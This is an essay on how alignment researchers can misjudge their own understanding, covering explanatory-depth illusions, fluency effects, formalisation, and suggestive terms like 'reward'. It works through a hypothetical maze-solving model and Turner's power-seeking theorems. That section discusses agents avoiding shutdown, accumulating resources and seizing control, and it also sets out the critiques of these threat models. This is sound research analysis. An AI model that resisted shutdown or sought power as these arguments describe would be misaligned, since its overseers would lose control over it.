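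Even if the illusion is mostly a misunderstanding of the question, a researcher can misunderstand it in the same way without a psychologist asking. Many terms in alignment describe what a system does, and someone who has mastered such a description may feel that they know how the system does it. The ambiguous question is therefore close to the one researchers may ask themselves in practice, but to measure how much they know, they should ask about the mechanism from the beginning.

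In the same experiment, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had some students first list things closely related to the zip and the pump and say how they differed, expecting this to improve their explanations. The explanations still stayed shallow, and the illusion grew, mainly for the zip. This is weak evidence on its own, but it's a reason to write an explanation before looking for analogies.

People also lower their ratings for things they haven't explained, which is a more serious complication. Ethan Meyers and colleagues reported this in 2023, and *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the same laboratory, examined it in six experiments. Participants who explained one thing, such as how a zip works, consistently lowered their ratings of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. They never wrote an explanation of snow, so they can't have found a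 gap in it. Presumably they concluded that they knew less than they thought about many subjects. A fall in someone's rating of their own theory could therefore reflect a general loss of confidence, and they need some way to tell how much of the fall is due to that.

The third complication is that experts can misjudge their own explanations. In *The curse of expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that people with more education accurately judged their explanations of generally familiar topics, but overrated their ability to explain topics from the field they had studied at university. Fisher and Keil's explanation was that people remember having understood something in detail, but don't notice how much of the detail they have forgotten. The experts in the study were graduates, not working researchers, who use the details more often. But a researcher who worked through a definition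 carefully three years ago, and has only cited it since, is in much the same position.

### Do scientists have the illusion too?

Ylikoski argues that scientists commonly overrate their understanding, and gives five reasons for thinking so. He treats understanding as an ability, chiefly the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different.

Only one of them depends on the experiments with laypeople. Scientists think with the same minds as everybody else, so if laypeople misjudge their explanations, scientists probably do as well. The other four are observations about scientific work:

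- Journals instruct authors on how to present data and methods, but not explanations, which authors often leave vague.
- Scientists have no expert's answer to compare their own with, and the standards for a correct explanation are themselves unclear.
- They rely on specialists whose understanding they can't inspect and who have reasons to exaggerate it.
- They mostly choose theories for their promise, and future understanding is even harder to judge than present understanding.

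The argument from shared minds is reasonable but incomplete. If people overrate their explanations partly because they seldom give any, scientists should overrate theirs less, because they lecture, write papers and answer referees. Ylikoski would reply that most differences between scientists and laypeople have nothing to do with judging explanations. Fisher and Keil's results partly support him, because their educated participants overrated their explanations of the very subject they had been trained in.

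The observations about scientific work are hard to dispute, but they show only that a scientist who overrated their understanding would have trouble finding out. A person without a reliable check could just as well underrate their understanding. Ylikoski concedes that some of the influences he describes might lead scientists to do so, and says he found little empirical research on the question. He presents his claims as hypotheses.

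There is still little direct evidence. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) goes further than Ylikoski and argues that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Its main example is linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. In the authors' experience, even researchers with good statistical training understand it less well than they think. The claim is plausible, and Keil helped discover the original effect, but the support comes from examples and from what the authors know of their colleagues, not from scientists rating their own understanding before and after writing an explanation.

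In a reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) asks whether scientists can be said to suffer from illusions in general, given that every explanation of a complex world is incomplete. The question helps define the illusion, which is being wrong about where an explanation stops. A physicist who uses a theory knowing that it doesn't explain its own constants has an incomplete explanation but no illusion. Writing an explanation out can correct a mistake about where it stops, even when it can't fill the gap.

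Ylikoski's point about journals is weaker for conceptual alignment research than for other fields, because the explanation is usually the whole paper, but his point about the missing expert is stronger. He also describes how scientists can confuse understanding a theory with understanding its subject, which seems especially likely in this field. Scientists work hard to master difficult concepts, and often have no other way to think about their subject. They can then mistake their real skill at drawing conclusions from the theory for skill at predicting or explaining the subject itself. Ylikoski notes that people can also understand false theories.

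### The procedure for an alignment concept

The experiment needs only a few changes to become a check that one person can carry out in an hour.

1. **Rate.** Write the claim down, including what it is meant to exclude. Rate from 1 to 7 how well you could explain the mechanism. Separately, write down how probable you think the claim is. Then rate your understanding of something unrelated, such as how a refrigerator works.
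2. **Explain.** Write the causal steps from beginning to end, without using the key term or any near-synonym.
3. **Answer a sceptic.** Answer one question that somebody who knew the mechanism could answer and somebody who knew only the term could not.
4. **Rate again.** Repeat all the ratings, and mark the first step that you couldn't support.

Ylikoski suggests saying what the claim excludes. He recommends stating what needs explaining as a contrast, "this rather than that", because people who seem to have rival explanations often turn out to be explaining slightly different things. Including the refrigerator addresses the problem that Meyers and colleagues found. If its rating falls as far as the concept's, the exercise has probably made the writer more modest without revealing much about the concept.

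The estimate of probability has to be separate because explaining a claim can make it seem more likely even while lowering the researcher's opinion of their own understanding. Ylikoski cites psychological research on an "explanation effect", in which people who have a story about how something could happen think it more likely to happen. A researcher could therefore finish the exercise more confident in the claim without having learned anything that bears on whether it is true.

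Banning the key term keeps the author from using it in place of a missing step. Ideally, a colleague chooses the sceptic's question, since the author will tend to think of questions that the explanation already answers. The procedure leaves out the last stage of the experiment, the expert's explanation, because no such explanation exists. It therefore loses the only stage that could show participants a gap they hadn't noticed themselves.

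### A worked case: "This trained model contains an optimiser"

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues called a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. They worried that training might produce a model with its own objective, different from the one its developers intended. So it matters whether a particular model contains an optimiser, and it's easy to feel that you know what the answer would mean.

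In an invented example, a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to get through mazes drawn on a grid. The network receives a picture of the whole maze, produces one move at a time, and earns reward when it reaches the exit. After training, it also finds the exit in most new mazes. A researcher concludes that the model contains an optimiser rather than a collection of rules of thumb, and gives this claim a probability of 80%. The researcher rates their understanding of the mechanism at 6 and their understanding of a refrigerator at 5.

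They then write the steps without "optimiser", "search", "goal", "plan" or "try".

| Step as written | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The network turns the picture into internal numbers that record where the walls, the exit and the model are. | This is likely, and a researcher could test it by trying to read the positions from those numbers. |
| One part of the network produces several possible routes. | Nothing yet. The researcher can't say which part does this, how many routes it produces or what form they take. |
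| Another part gives each route a score, which is higher if the route ends at the exit. | Nothing yet. The researcher inferred the score from the fact that the model reaches the exit. |
| The network compares the scores and makes the first move of the best route. | The network does make a move, but the comparison is a guess. |
| Training produced these parts because networks that had them earned more reward. | Reward depended only on the moves, so any mechanism that made the same moves would have earned the same reward. |

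The explanation stops at the second row. The three middle steps only restate the definition of an optimiser in three sentences, though they look like a mechanism. Ylikoski lists this kind of circularity among the likely sources of the illusion, and thinks it may be common in highly theoretical work, where people find it hard to define their concepts precisely. The last step doesn't fill the gap either. Networks that compare routes may do better across many different mazes than networks that follow simple rules, or training may find them more easily. Those would be reasons to expect route comparison, but the researcher hasn't given them.

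Writing the steps out also makes it easier to think of other mechanisms. The model might follow rules of thumb, such as "head for the top right and turn back at dead ends", which would work well if most of the exits in the test mazes were at the top right. Or it might label the squares by distance. The exit gets 0, the open squares next to it get 1, the squares next to those get 2, and so on. The model then always steps to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. This method finds a shortest route through any maze that has one, but the model never produces two routes and compares them.

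Two researchers might disagree about whether a maze model that labels squares contains an optimiser. One might say it does, because it picks the best available move according to a score, while the other might say it doesn't, because it never considers alternative routes. Both know exactly how the model works, so no further fact about it would settle the disagreement. They would have to decide what they wanted the word "optimiser" for.

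A sceptic might now ask what the researcher could change inside the model to make it go, just as skilfully, to somewhere other than the exit. The question matters because the original worry about optimisers was that a system could keep its skill while pursuing a different objective. If the model labels squares by distance, moving the 0 to another square would redirect it. If it compares routes, changing the scores would. But if it follows rules of thumb, there may be nothing to change, because its skill and its destination come from the same rules. The researcher can't say where in the network to make such a change, or whether any such place exists.

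Suppose the researcher now rates their understanding of the mechanism at 3 and of a refrigerator at 4. The refrigerator rating has fallen by one point even though they never tried to explain how one works, so about one of the three points lost on the mechanism may reflect general modesty. They also lower their probability for the claim from 80% to 60%. That change is justified because they have thought of rules of thumb that would produce much of the same behaviour. The gaps in their explanation would not have justified it alone, since a model can contain an optimiser that nobody can describe.

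The original 6 had some basis. The researcher was probably thinking of something like a conventional chess program, in which a programmer wrote the code that generates moves and scores positions, and they may have understood that very well. Their mistake was to assume that because they understood search, they understood this network. Shiffrin and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in people who think they understand how memories form because they know the anatomy of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory requires.

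The researcher now has a narrower claim, that the model reaches exits in unfamiliar mazes by a method nobody has identified. They can investigate the method by putting exits in unusual places and checking whether the model still finds them. If it keeps heading for the top right, that makes it much more likely that the model uses rules of thumb. If it finds the exits, the researcher still has to work out whether it labels squares or compares routes, though for some purposes the difference may not matter.

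### What the check misses

A good writer can produce a smooth explanation that is wrong. In the 1690s, the diarist Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three results was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first, which has a probability of about 67%, compared with 62% and 60% for the others. But as Shiffrin and colleagues relate, he also explained the result in words, and that explanation was wrong. Newton would presumably have rated his understanding highly both before and after writing it. The explanation would have given wrong answers to slight variations of the problem, so someone could have exposed the error by asking him about one. A variation on the original case is therefore often a good question for a sceptic to ask.

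Ylikoski recommends a stricter form of writing, in which the author presents the explanation as a deduction that states every assumption and ends with the thing to be explained. This brings out background assumptions that ordinary prose can leave unsaid. But he warns that it doesn't stop people from using filler terms, and that a circular argument is still a valid deduction. In the maze example, a premise could refer to "a part that scores routes" and the conclusion would still follow.

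The check can also be too harsh. Most people can use a zip, however badly they explain its mechanism. Shiffrin and colleagues mention scientists whose mathematical models for designing aircraft wings work well, though the scientists admit that they can't fully explain them. Faraday might have scored poorly on a test of electromagnetism that asked for every step. Ylikoski allows that people can have tacit understanding, which lets them predict or control something without being able to say how, but he thinks science requires them to make it explicit eventually. For a new idea, that may take some years. If its author can't yet write out the steps but can reliably predict what will happen in new cases, those predictions are better evidence about the idea than the rating is.

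## Separating an idea's elegance from its content

A written explanation can convince people partly because it reads well. Processing fluency is how easily people take in a statement, a formula or an image, and they tend to treat that ease as a sign of quality. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. Reber and Schwarz later argued, with Piotr Winkielman, that fluency also explains much of what people find beautiful. Symmetrical, familiar and high-contrast things are easy to take in, and that ease is pleasant. If they are right, when a theorist finds an idea beautiful and concludes that it is probably true, both judgements may come from the same ease, so the idea's beauty may not be separate evidence that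 it is true.

Treating ease of understanding as a sign of truth is reasonable on most everyday subjects. People hear true statements about them more often than false ones, so a statement that seems easy because it is familiar probably has some truth in it. But a new idea about agency isn't familiar in this way, and its author can make it easier to understand just by drawing a better diagram.

### Symmetry, equations and irrelevant detail

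Mathematicians often say that beauty guides them towards the truth. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, tested a very simple version of this. They showed people additions made of dot patterns instead of numerals and had them decide quickly whether each sum was correct. People accepted more of the sums when the patterns were symmetrical, including more of the wrong ones. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, people would have rejected more of the wrong sums. A researcher with a month to check a proof would presumably rely on symmetry much less than these participants did. Someone judging a definition of agency can also take a month, but has no equivalent of counting the dots to check whether the definition is right.

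Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that people there were too impressed by equations. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among islanders who fish and hunt turtles, the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each participant, one of the two abstracts ended with an added sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

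| Field of participant's degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect was small compared with the ordinary variation between readers. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson didn't test whether mathematical training itself made the difference, and people who study science differ from others in many ways.

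The top row is little reassurance about alignment research, even though many alignment researchers have technical degrees. The equation in the experiment was nonsense, which a trained reader can notice. The equations in an alignment paper are usually correct and on topic, but they may not describe the thing the paper is meant to be about, and knowing more mathematics doesn't settle whether they do.

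Irrelevant detail from a more basic science may also make an explanation more appealing, though the evidence for this has weakened. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, an early report of work published in a journal in 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor wrote good and bad explanations of findings from six sciences. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby. The bad explanation was that the lizards are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, which doesn't explain why another male should matter. Some participants read the explanations with an added detail from a lower-level science, such as that aggression goes with raised testosterone. Experts had confirmed that these details explained nothing further. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 259 participants rated explanations with the extra detail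 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for those without it. In social science, however, the extra detail lowered the ratings.

Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, couldn't reproduce the effect in three experiments, even with some of the original materials. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records another failed replication from 2023. That failure is weaker evidence against the effect, because participants didn't clearly prefer the good explanations to the bad ones either, which suggests that the study had little chance of detecting any effect.

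The older, narrower finding that irrelevant neuroscience improves people's opinion of psychological explanations has better support. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect on laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In its classroom experiment, however, biology and biochemistry students rated a good explanation lower with neuroscience (0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without it (0.83). Mentioning a network's circuits therefore won't automatically make a weak claim about its goals persuasive, but it is more likely to persuade readers who know little about networks.

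### A remedy that failed

If ease misleads people, making an idea harder to read might seem to help. In a famous experiment from 2007, 40 Princeton students answered three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat cost a dollar more than the ball, and students had to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people first think of ten. Students who received the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. Apparently, struggling with the print made them think harder.

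*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.42 with the hard-to-read font and 1.43 with the normal one. The original difference had come entirely from one problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font had solved. In a larger sample of Princeton students, half solved it, so the original normal-font group had probably done badly by chance.

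People took slightly longer over the hard font, about 53 seconds compared with 50. They may have just needed more time to read it, and Meyer and colleagues found little evidence that they reasoned more carefully. A researcher who distrusts a polished argument will therefore have to change its content, because changing how it looks isn't enough.

### What formalisation adds

Formalisation means replacing an informal concept with a mathematical definition. The result may be elegant, but the better reason to do it is that it limits what a writer can leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, suggested asking whether you understand a property well enough to write a computer program that has it. The researcher in the maze example wrote that one part of the network "produces several possible routes". To turn that sentence into a working program, a programmer would have to decide how many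 routes to produce and how to represent them. The program's purpose is to test the programmer's understanding, so it doesn't need to do anything useful. For the same reason, a formal definition that looks premature can be worth writing even if nobody uses it.

A written definition also fixes a term's meaning. Without one, someone who says that "agents seek power" can shift between several meanings of "power" in one conversation, a confusion Shimi lists as the private motte-and-bailey. Once a definition is written down, other people can derive consequences from it that its author didn't foresee and may not like.

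Shimi accepts these arguments, and thinks that anyone who had completely deconfused a concept could express it as a mathematical model or a program. But people can also write a definition for a concept they haven't understood. Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes how this happens. A researcher's argument fails when a colleague questions it, and the researcher turns to equations because mathematics at least feels like real work. They hurriedly write a definition, then study it instead of the concept. Shimi admits to having done this with goal-directedness, the property of acting in pursuit of a goal, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed it out at the time.

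Researchers with a mathematical background may also judge a definition by the wrong standards. They admire sophisticated tools, minimal assumptions and very general results, but in Shimi's experience most good formal work in alignment uses only simple tools such as graphs and probability. Shimi considers it a flaw if an elegant model loses a crucial detail of the concept.

Wentworth defines a concept for one use at a time, without trying to capture every intuition about it, and combines the results only after at least three uses. He compares this to triangulating a point on a map, and picks uses that seem as different from one another as possible. For agency, they might be predicting a bacterium's behavior, regulating a company and switching off a robot. If a definition works very well for the robot but makes no sense for the bacterium, researchers can reject it before anyone builds a theory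 on it.

Shimi gives philosophers and social scientists the opposite advice, which is to make more mathematical models. Eriksson found that people from the humanities and social sciences were among those impressed by a meaningless equation, but people who have built a few bad models themselves are probably harder to impress.

### Mathematics for effect

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised what they called "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers or obscure a point rather than clarify it. Some papers, for example, include a theorem that has little to do with their main claim. Lipton and Steinhardt cited the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It included a proof that the method works on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region, but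 the problems neural networks pose have a much more rugged shape. They also criticised one of Steinhardt's own papers for including theory that had limited relevance but might make the work look deep.

Researchers found an error in the convergence proof for Adam, but people kept using the algorithm because it trained networks well. The theorem was evidently not why anyone trusted it. A conceptual paper usually has no such record of success, so readers may have little besides the argument to go on. They can still test whether a theorem is there for effect by removing it and checking whether the paper's conclusion is just as well supported.

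Researchers can now write proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer verify every step, and AI systems often produce such proofs. But like the proofs about logical induction, a verified proof can't show that its definitions capture the intended concept. Suppose someone defines a "safe agent" so strictly that no agent could meet the definition. The computer will correctly accept a proof that every safe agent obeys its developers, and also a proof that every safe agent disobeys them, because there are no safe agents to serve as counterexamples. Giving one example that meets a new definition and one that doesn't is an easy precaution against this.

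### A worked case: the power-seeking theorems

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it informally in 2012. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seemed to give it a mathematical basis.

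A toy example illustrates most of the idea. An agent has two actions. One leads to end state A, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can go on to end state B, C or D. Both routes take equally long, and the agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. Only the end states carry reward, and we draw their four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

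The agent does best by heading for the end state with the highest reward. Ties have zero probability, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A has a one in four chance of being the best, so going to the room is optimal for three quarters of the draws. If the room led to 99 end states instead of three, going there would be optimal for 99% of the draws.

The theorems don't assume that rewards are drawn independently. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Turner and colleagues took a set of rewards and considered the ways of shuffling them among the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 9, 5, 2 and 1 to the four end states. The 9 goes to A in six of them and to B, C or D in the other 18, so going to the room is again best in three quarters of the cases. The same would be true for any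 four different numbers. Turner and colleagues meant most shuffles of this kind when they wrote about what holds for "most" reward functions.

They also defined power:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state s. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onward if it acted optimally, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the fraction γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have.

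In the toy choice, this formula reduces to the average reward of the best end state still within reach. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for an agent that can reach only A and 3/4 for an agent in the room, so the room has more power.

In many models, an agent that is switched off stays in a single state forever, while an agent that stays on can still reach several states. An optimal agent in these models would therefore avoid shutdown under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents giving enough weight to rewards in the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

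"Most goals lead to seeking power" is a memorable summary. Stated without the word "power" or the formula, the toy result is that if we shuffle rewards among outcomes, the best outcome will usually be in the larger group of outcomes. This is true but slightly dull, and it contains nothing about people, resources or control. Thorstad points out that an agent seeking power in the technical sense might be putting itself in a better position to benefit humanity or save the whales.

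### From the theorems to trained systems

To conclude that a trained system will seek power in a dangerous way, we need several further assumptions:

- The system chooses well enough for a result about optimal choices to say something about it. Turner and colleagues themselves cautioned that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that they hadn't proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.
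- The system pursues outcomes, as opposed to following rules or habits that happened to earn reward in training.
- The goals that training produces are spread over possible outcomes roughly as a random shuffle would spread them.
- The states in the model match differences that the system cares about.
- In the real world, keeping options open requires taking resources or control away from people.
- The system would take enough to do serious harm, and none of its other goals would restrain it.

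The random shuffle is especially doubtful, because developers choose rewards on purpose. In the toy choice, a developer who wants the agent to go to A can give A the highest reward, which makes going there always optimal. One critic imagined a game of up to a million steps in which each possible reward function rewards the agent for stopping at one specific step. Under most of these functions, it is best to play on past step 436, but someone could still train an agent to quit at step 436. Thorstad likewise objects that an agent acts on its own values, so we can learn little about what it will do from how it would behave under shuffled values.

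A defender could reply that developers don't fully control which goals a system learns. Thorstad grants this, and mentions an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. But goals that nobody chose needn't be random. The agent came to value keys because it needed them in training, and we can't learn that by counting outcomes.

Whoever designs the model also partly decides how many states it has. Suppose A stands for shutdown, and we replace it with five end states, in each of which the machine harmlessly counts sheep in a different way. There are now eight end states, and the quiet option is optimal for five eighths of the draws. Thorstad builds a larger version called Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal under most reward functions.

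Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers could remove the danger by offering it to them. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it means that we can't tell what agents will do by counting states. A running machine may well have far more meaningfully different futures open to it than one that is switched off, but that is a claim about the world that needs a separate argument.

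An agent that prefers to keep its options open won't necessarily seek resources either. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open, but argued that disempowering humans could close some off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Agents also usually have more than one goal. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, although the money would help with many things.

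### Turner's reservations and the replies

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner used the paper to argue that maximising an objective was the wrong frame for producing the properties we want from advanced AI. On that reading, the paper's theorems are a reason to avoid building a certain kind of system rather than a prediction about every system.

A longer dispute concerned whether anyone should study optimal behaviour at all. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued that the best possible behaviour in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require unlimited computing power. An optimal human, for example, might be born knowing almost everything useful. Ngo thought optimal behaviour was different from skill, closer to having a cheat sheet, and resembled skill only in very simple cases. Turner answered that scientists often start with a simplification,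 such as treating a cow as a sphere, and then add the details that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications make people understand a subject less well.

Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right, and called not listening a serious error that made the work much less impactful. Turner also came to think that the 2021 paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained system aims for, when reward is a signal that changes the system during training and the system may end up aiming for something else. The paper now carries disclaimers to that effect, and Turner has extended the point into a criticism of the field's vocabulary.

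These objections are to how people apply the theorems, and Turner still likes the mathematics. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the requirement that agents act optimally. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal or some other setting can redirect it to different outcomes. In the toy choice, suppose an agent goes to its best end state 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Averaged over all the shuffles, it still goes to the room three quarters of the time, and so does an agent that always chooses the worst end state. This answers part of Ngo's objection, because the result no longer depends on perfect behaviour, though it still assumes a random spread of goals. It also shows how much of the result comes from counting, since neither intelligence nor ambition matters.

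*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticises the theorems for assuming that an agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards over time, and for making substantial assumptions about the choices the agent faces. It still defends the idea that power is a convergent goal as "importantly right". It formalises power in several other ways and shows that each version is convergent to some degree, but argues that such results are more likely to predict the behaviour of AI systems that will have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. It doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

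That more limited claim seems reasonable. The theorems show that a machine could avoid being switched off even if nobody had given it a survival instinct, which people might not otherwise believe. The toy choice includes no reward for survival, yet most shuffles favour the action that keeps the agent's options open. This is some progress by the working definition. The theorems don't rule out a trained system that accepts shutdown, or one that doesn't seek resources. A reader who finished the 2021 paper confident that trained systems would seize power probably treated the mathematics as if it supplied the missing assumptions.

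### Restating an idea and naming what it rules out

A reader can separate an idea's elegance from its content by restating it in plain sentences, without its formula, diagram or slogan, and then naming something it rules out. The restatement can be long and ugly, but it should include what each part of the formula would be in one real case. For the power-seeking theorems, that means identifying the end states of a customer-service chatbot, and someone who can't identify them doesn't yet have a result about chatbots. If the idea came with a picture, it also helps to redraw the picture in another reasonable way, as with the five kinds of sheep-counting, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

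An idea should rule out something that a sensible person has believed or that somebody might observe. For example, it might rule out the belief that an agent needs a survival instinct to avoid shutdown. The claim that no agent can both reach an outcome and be unable to reach it fails this test because it rules out only a contradiction. An author who can't find anything that the idea rules out in this sense may have a useful way of talking, but shouldn't yet claim to have discovered anything about AI systems.

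Some good ideas, such as Maxwell's equations, lose most of their content when restated in ordinary prose. In such cases, a small worked example with actual numbers can replace the restatement. Readers can also dismiss an idea too quickly once it sounds plain. Someone might reject "the best outcome is usually in the larger group" as a platitude without noticing that it contradicts what they had assumed about survival instincts.

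## Unpacking technical terms and suggestive names

A person who restates an idea in plain sentences will probably leave some technical terms in place, and a term can hide a gap as well as a formula can. A suggestive name is a technical term whose everyday meaning implies more than anyone has shown. For example, outside reinforcement learning, "reward" means something a person wants and enjoys. Unpacking such a term means replacing it with a description of what happens, then checking whether the sentence still seems true.

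### From "UNDERSTAND" to "reward"

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote a memo, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", complaining about the names his colleagues gave to parts of their programs. Programmers had learned to name code after its purpose. McDermott thought this was liberating when everybody already knew how to do the job, as with a routine called SORT. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything, so researchers who called a routine UNDERSTAND were assuming what they still had to show. McDermott thought the name would mislead the researcher more than anyone else.

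He suggested two alternatives. The researcher could call the routine G0034, which means nothing, and see whether anybody still believed it carried out some part of understanding. Or the researcher could name it after what it does. NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER is much less exciting than UNDERSTAND, but it gives readers a theory they can disagree with, namely that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network.

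McDermott found the same fault in Conniver, a programming language he had helped to design. Its multiple databases were called CONTEXTS, as if a program could now easily understand a sentence in context. He also joked that if people had called mechanical translation "word-by-word text manipulation", they might still be getting government money for it.

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2008 in a blog post, "Dreams of AI Design", about people who give suggestive names to nonsense and then find meaning in it. Many alignment researchers read the post. Turner (2024) argued in *Dreams of AI alignment* that these researchers, Turner included, went on to make the same mistake. The table shows some of the terms Turner listed and what the everyday meaning of each adds.

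| Term | What it refers to | What the everyday meaning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that strengthens the behaviour that came before it | The system wants the number |
| Agent | Whatever comes out of reinforcement learning | The system has a will of its own |
| Objective | The formula that scores a model during training | The model's choices aim at a high score |
| Discount rate | A training setting that gives later rewards less weight | The finished system cares less about the distant future |
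| Optimal | A state that further training no longer changes | Nothing could do better |

The list included "optimal" and "power-seeking", and both ideas are in the title of Turner's own 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In the discussion below the essay, Turner estimated having wasted about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, because of such words. The figure can't be exact, since it depends on what Turner would have done otherwise, and someone who regrets a line of research may blame the vocabulary for mistakes that had other causes. But Turner had already read Yudkowsky's warning about suggestive names, and it evidently didn't help much.

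The commenter mesaoptimizer thought that Yudkowsky's post had warned about a slightly different error. In the commenter's programming analogy, Yudkowsky was concerned with people who confuse a variable named "five" with the value 5. Most of the terms on Turner's list refer to something real, such as the number that a training program computes. People misuse them by switching between the real thing and an older, vaguer idea, as in Shimi's private motte-and-bailey. This is harder to notice than an empty name because both meanings are legitimate and a speaker can defend either one. The commenter admitted to having made the mistake dozens of times and no longer endorsed the concept behind their own username.

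### How much the words explain

Turner went further and said that much of the case for AI accident risk came down to "a set of subtle word games". Turner's evidence was a pattern of noticing a dubious word, talking to the person who had used it, and finding a reasoning mistake that matched the word. This suggests that the words and the mistakes occur together, but Turner had no comparison group of people who avoided the words. People's beliefs could also influence their choice of words, since someone who already believes that a trained system will want high scores will find "reward" a natural name for them. One commenter remarked that optimists about AI will tend to think the names bias people, while pessimists will often think the names point people towards useful metaphors.

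Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that hardly anyone disputed that the terms were suggestive, but that this was little evidence about whether the arguments for risk depended on them. Astronomers still say the Sun rises, and this doesn't cause them to make mistakes about orbits. Turner answered that the claim about word games was a separate belief, which the essay wasn't meant to support.

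They then discussed Ajeya Cotra's argument that developers who trained a powerful system by reinforcement learning, without special precautions, could end up with one that seized control. Greenblatt said the argument would still stand if one replaced "reward" throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word "reward", it became harder to justify singling out particular guesses about such a system's long-term goals.

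Greenblatt's substitution is a good test of whether an argument depends on a name. Here it didn't produce agreement, but it made the disagreement more precise. Without the word "reward", they still disagreed about what a system trained this way would come to pursue, a question that experiments can address. Greenblatt also conceded that the word might make the argument seem stronger than it was.

Another commenter worried that conversation suffers when people police each other's language. By "expectation" this commenter meant a weighted average over probabilities, and had never taken the word to imply a consciousness that anticipates things. The commenter argued that if somebody draws a false conclusion from a loaded term, a critic should be able to unpack the term and point to the bad step, and that until then it is fairer to assume the speaker isn't confused. Turner replied that loose language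 is some evidence of loose reasoning, though not enough to justify correcting people, and that the essay had mainly recommended using better terms in private thought. That division seems sensible, because researchers can check their own words far more often than they could check a colleague's without ruining the conversation.

Turner had also concluded that the alignment community as a whole had failed. Another commenter agreed that only a handful of people understood the arguments for AI risk well enough to avoid the traps, but said that a field's success depends much more on its best performance than on its average. A long list of weak arguments can also unfairly discredit people who never made them. The claim about best performance is right about discoveries, since one correct theory is worth more than any number of muddled ones, but it is less useful to outsiders, who have to work out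 who the best thinkers are before relying on them.

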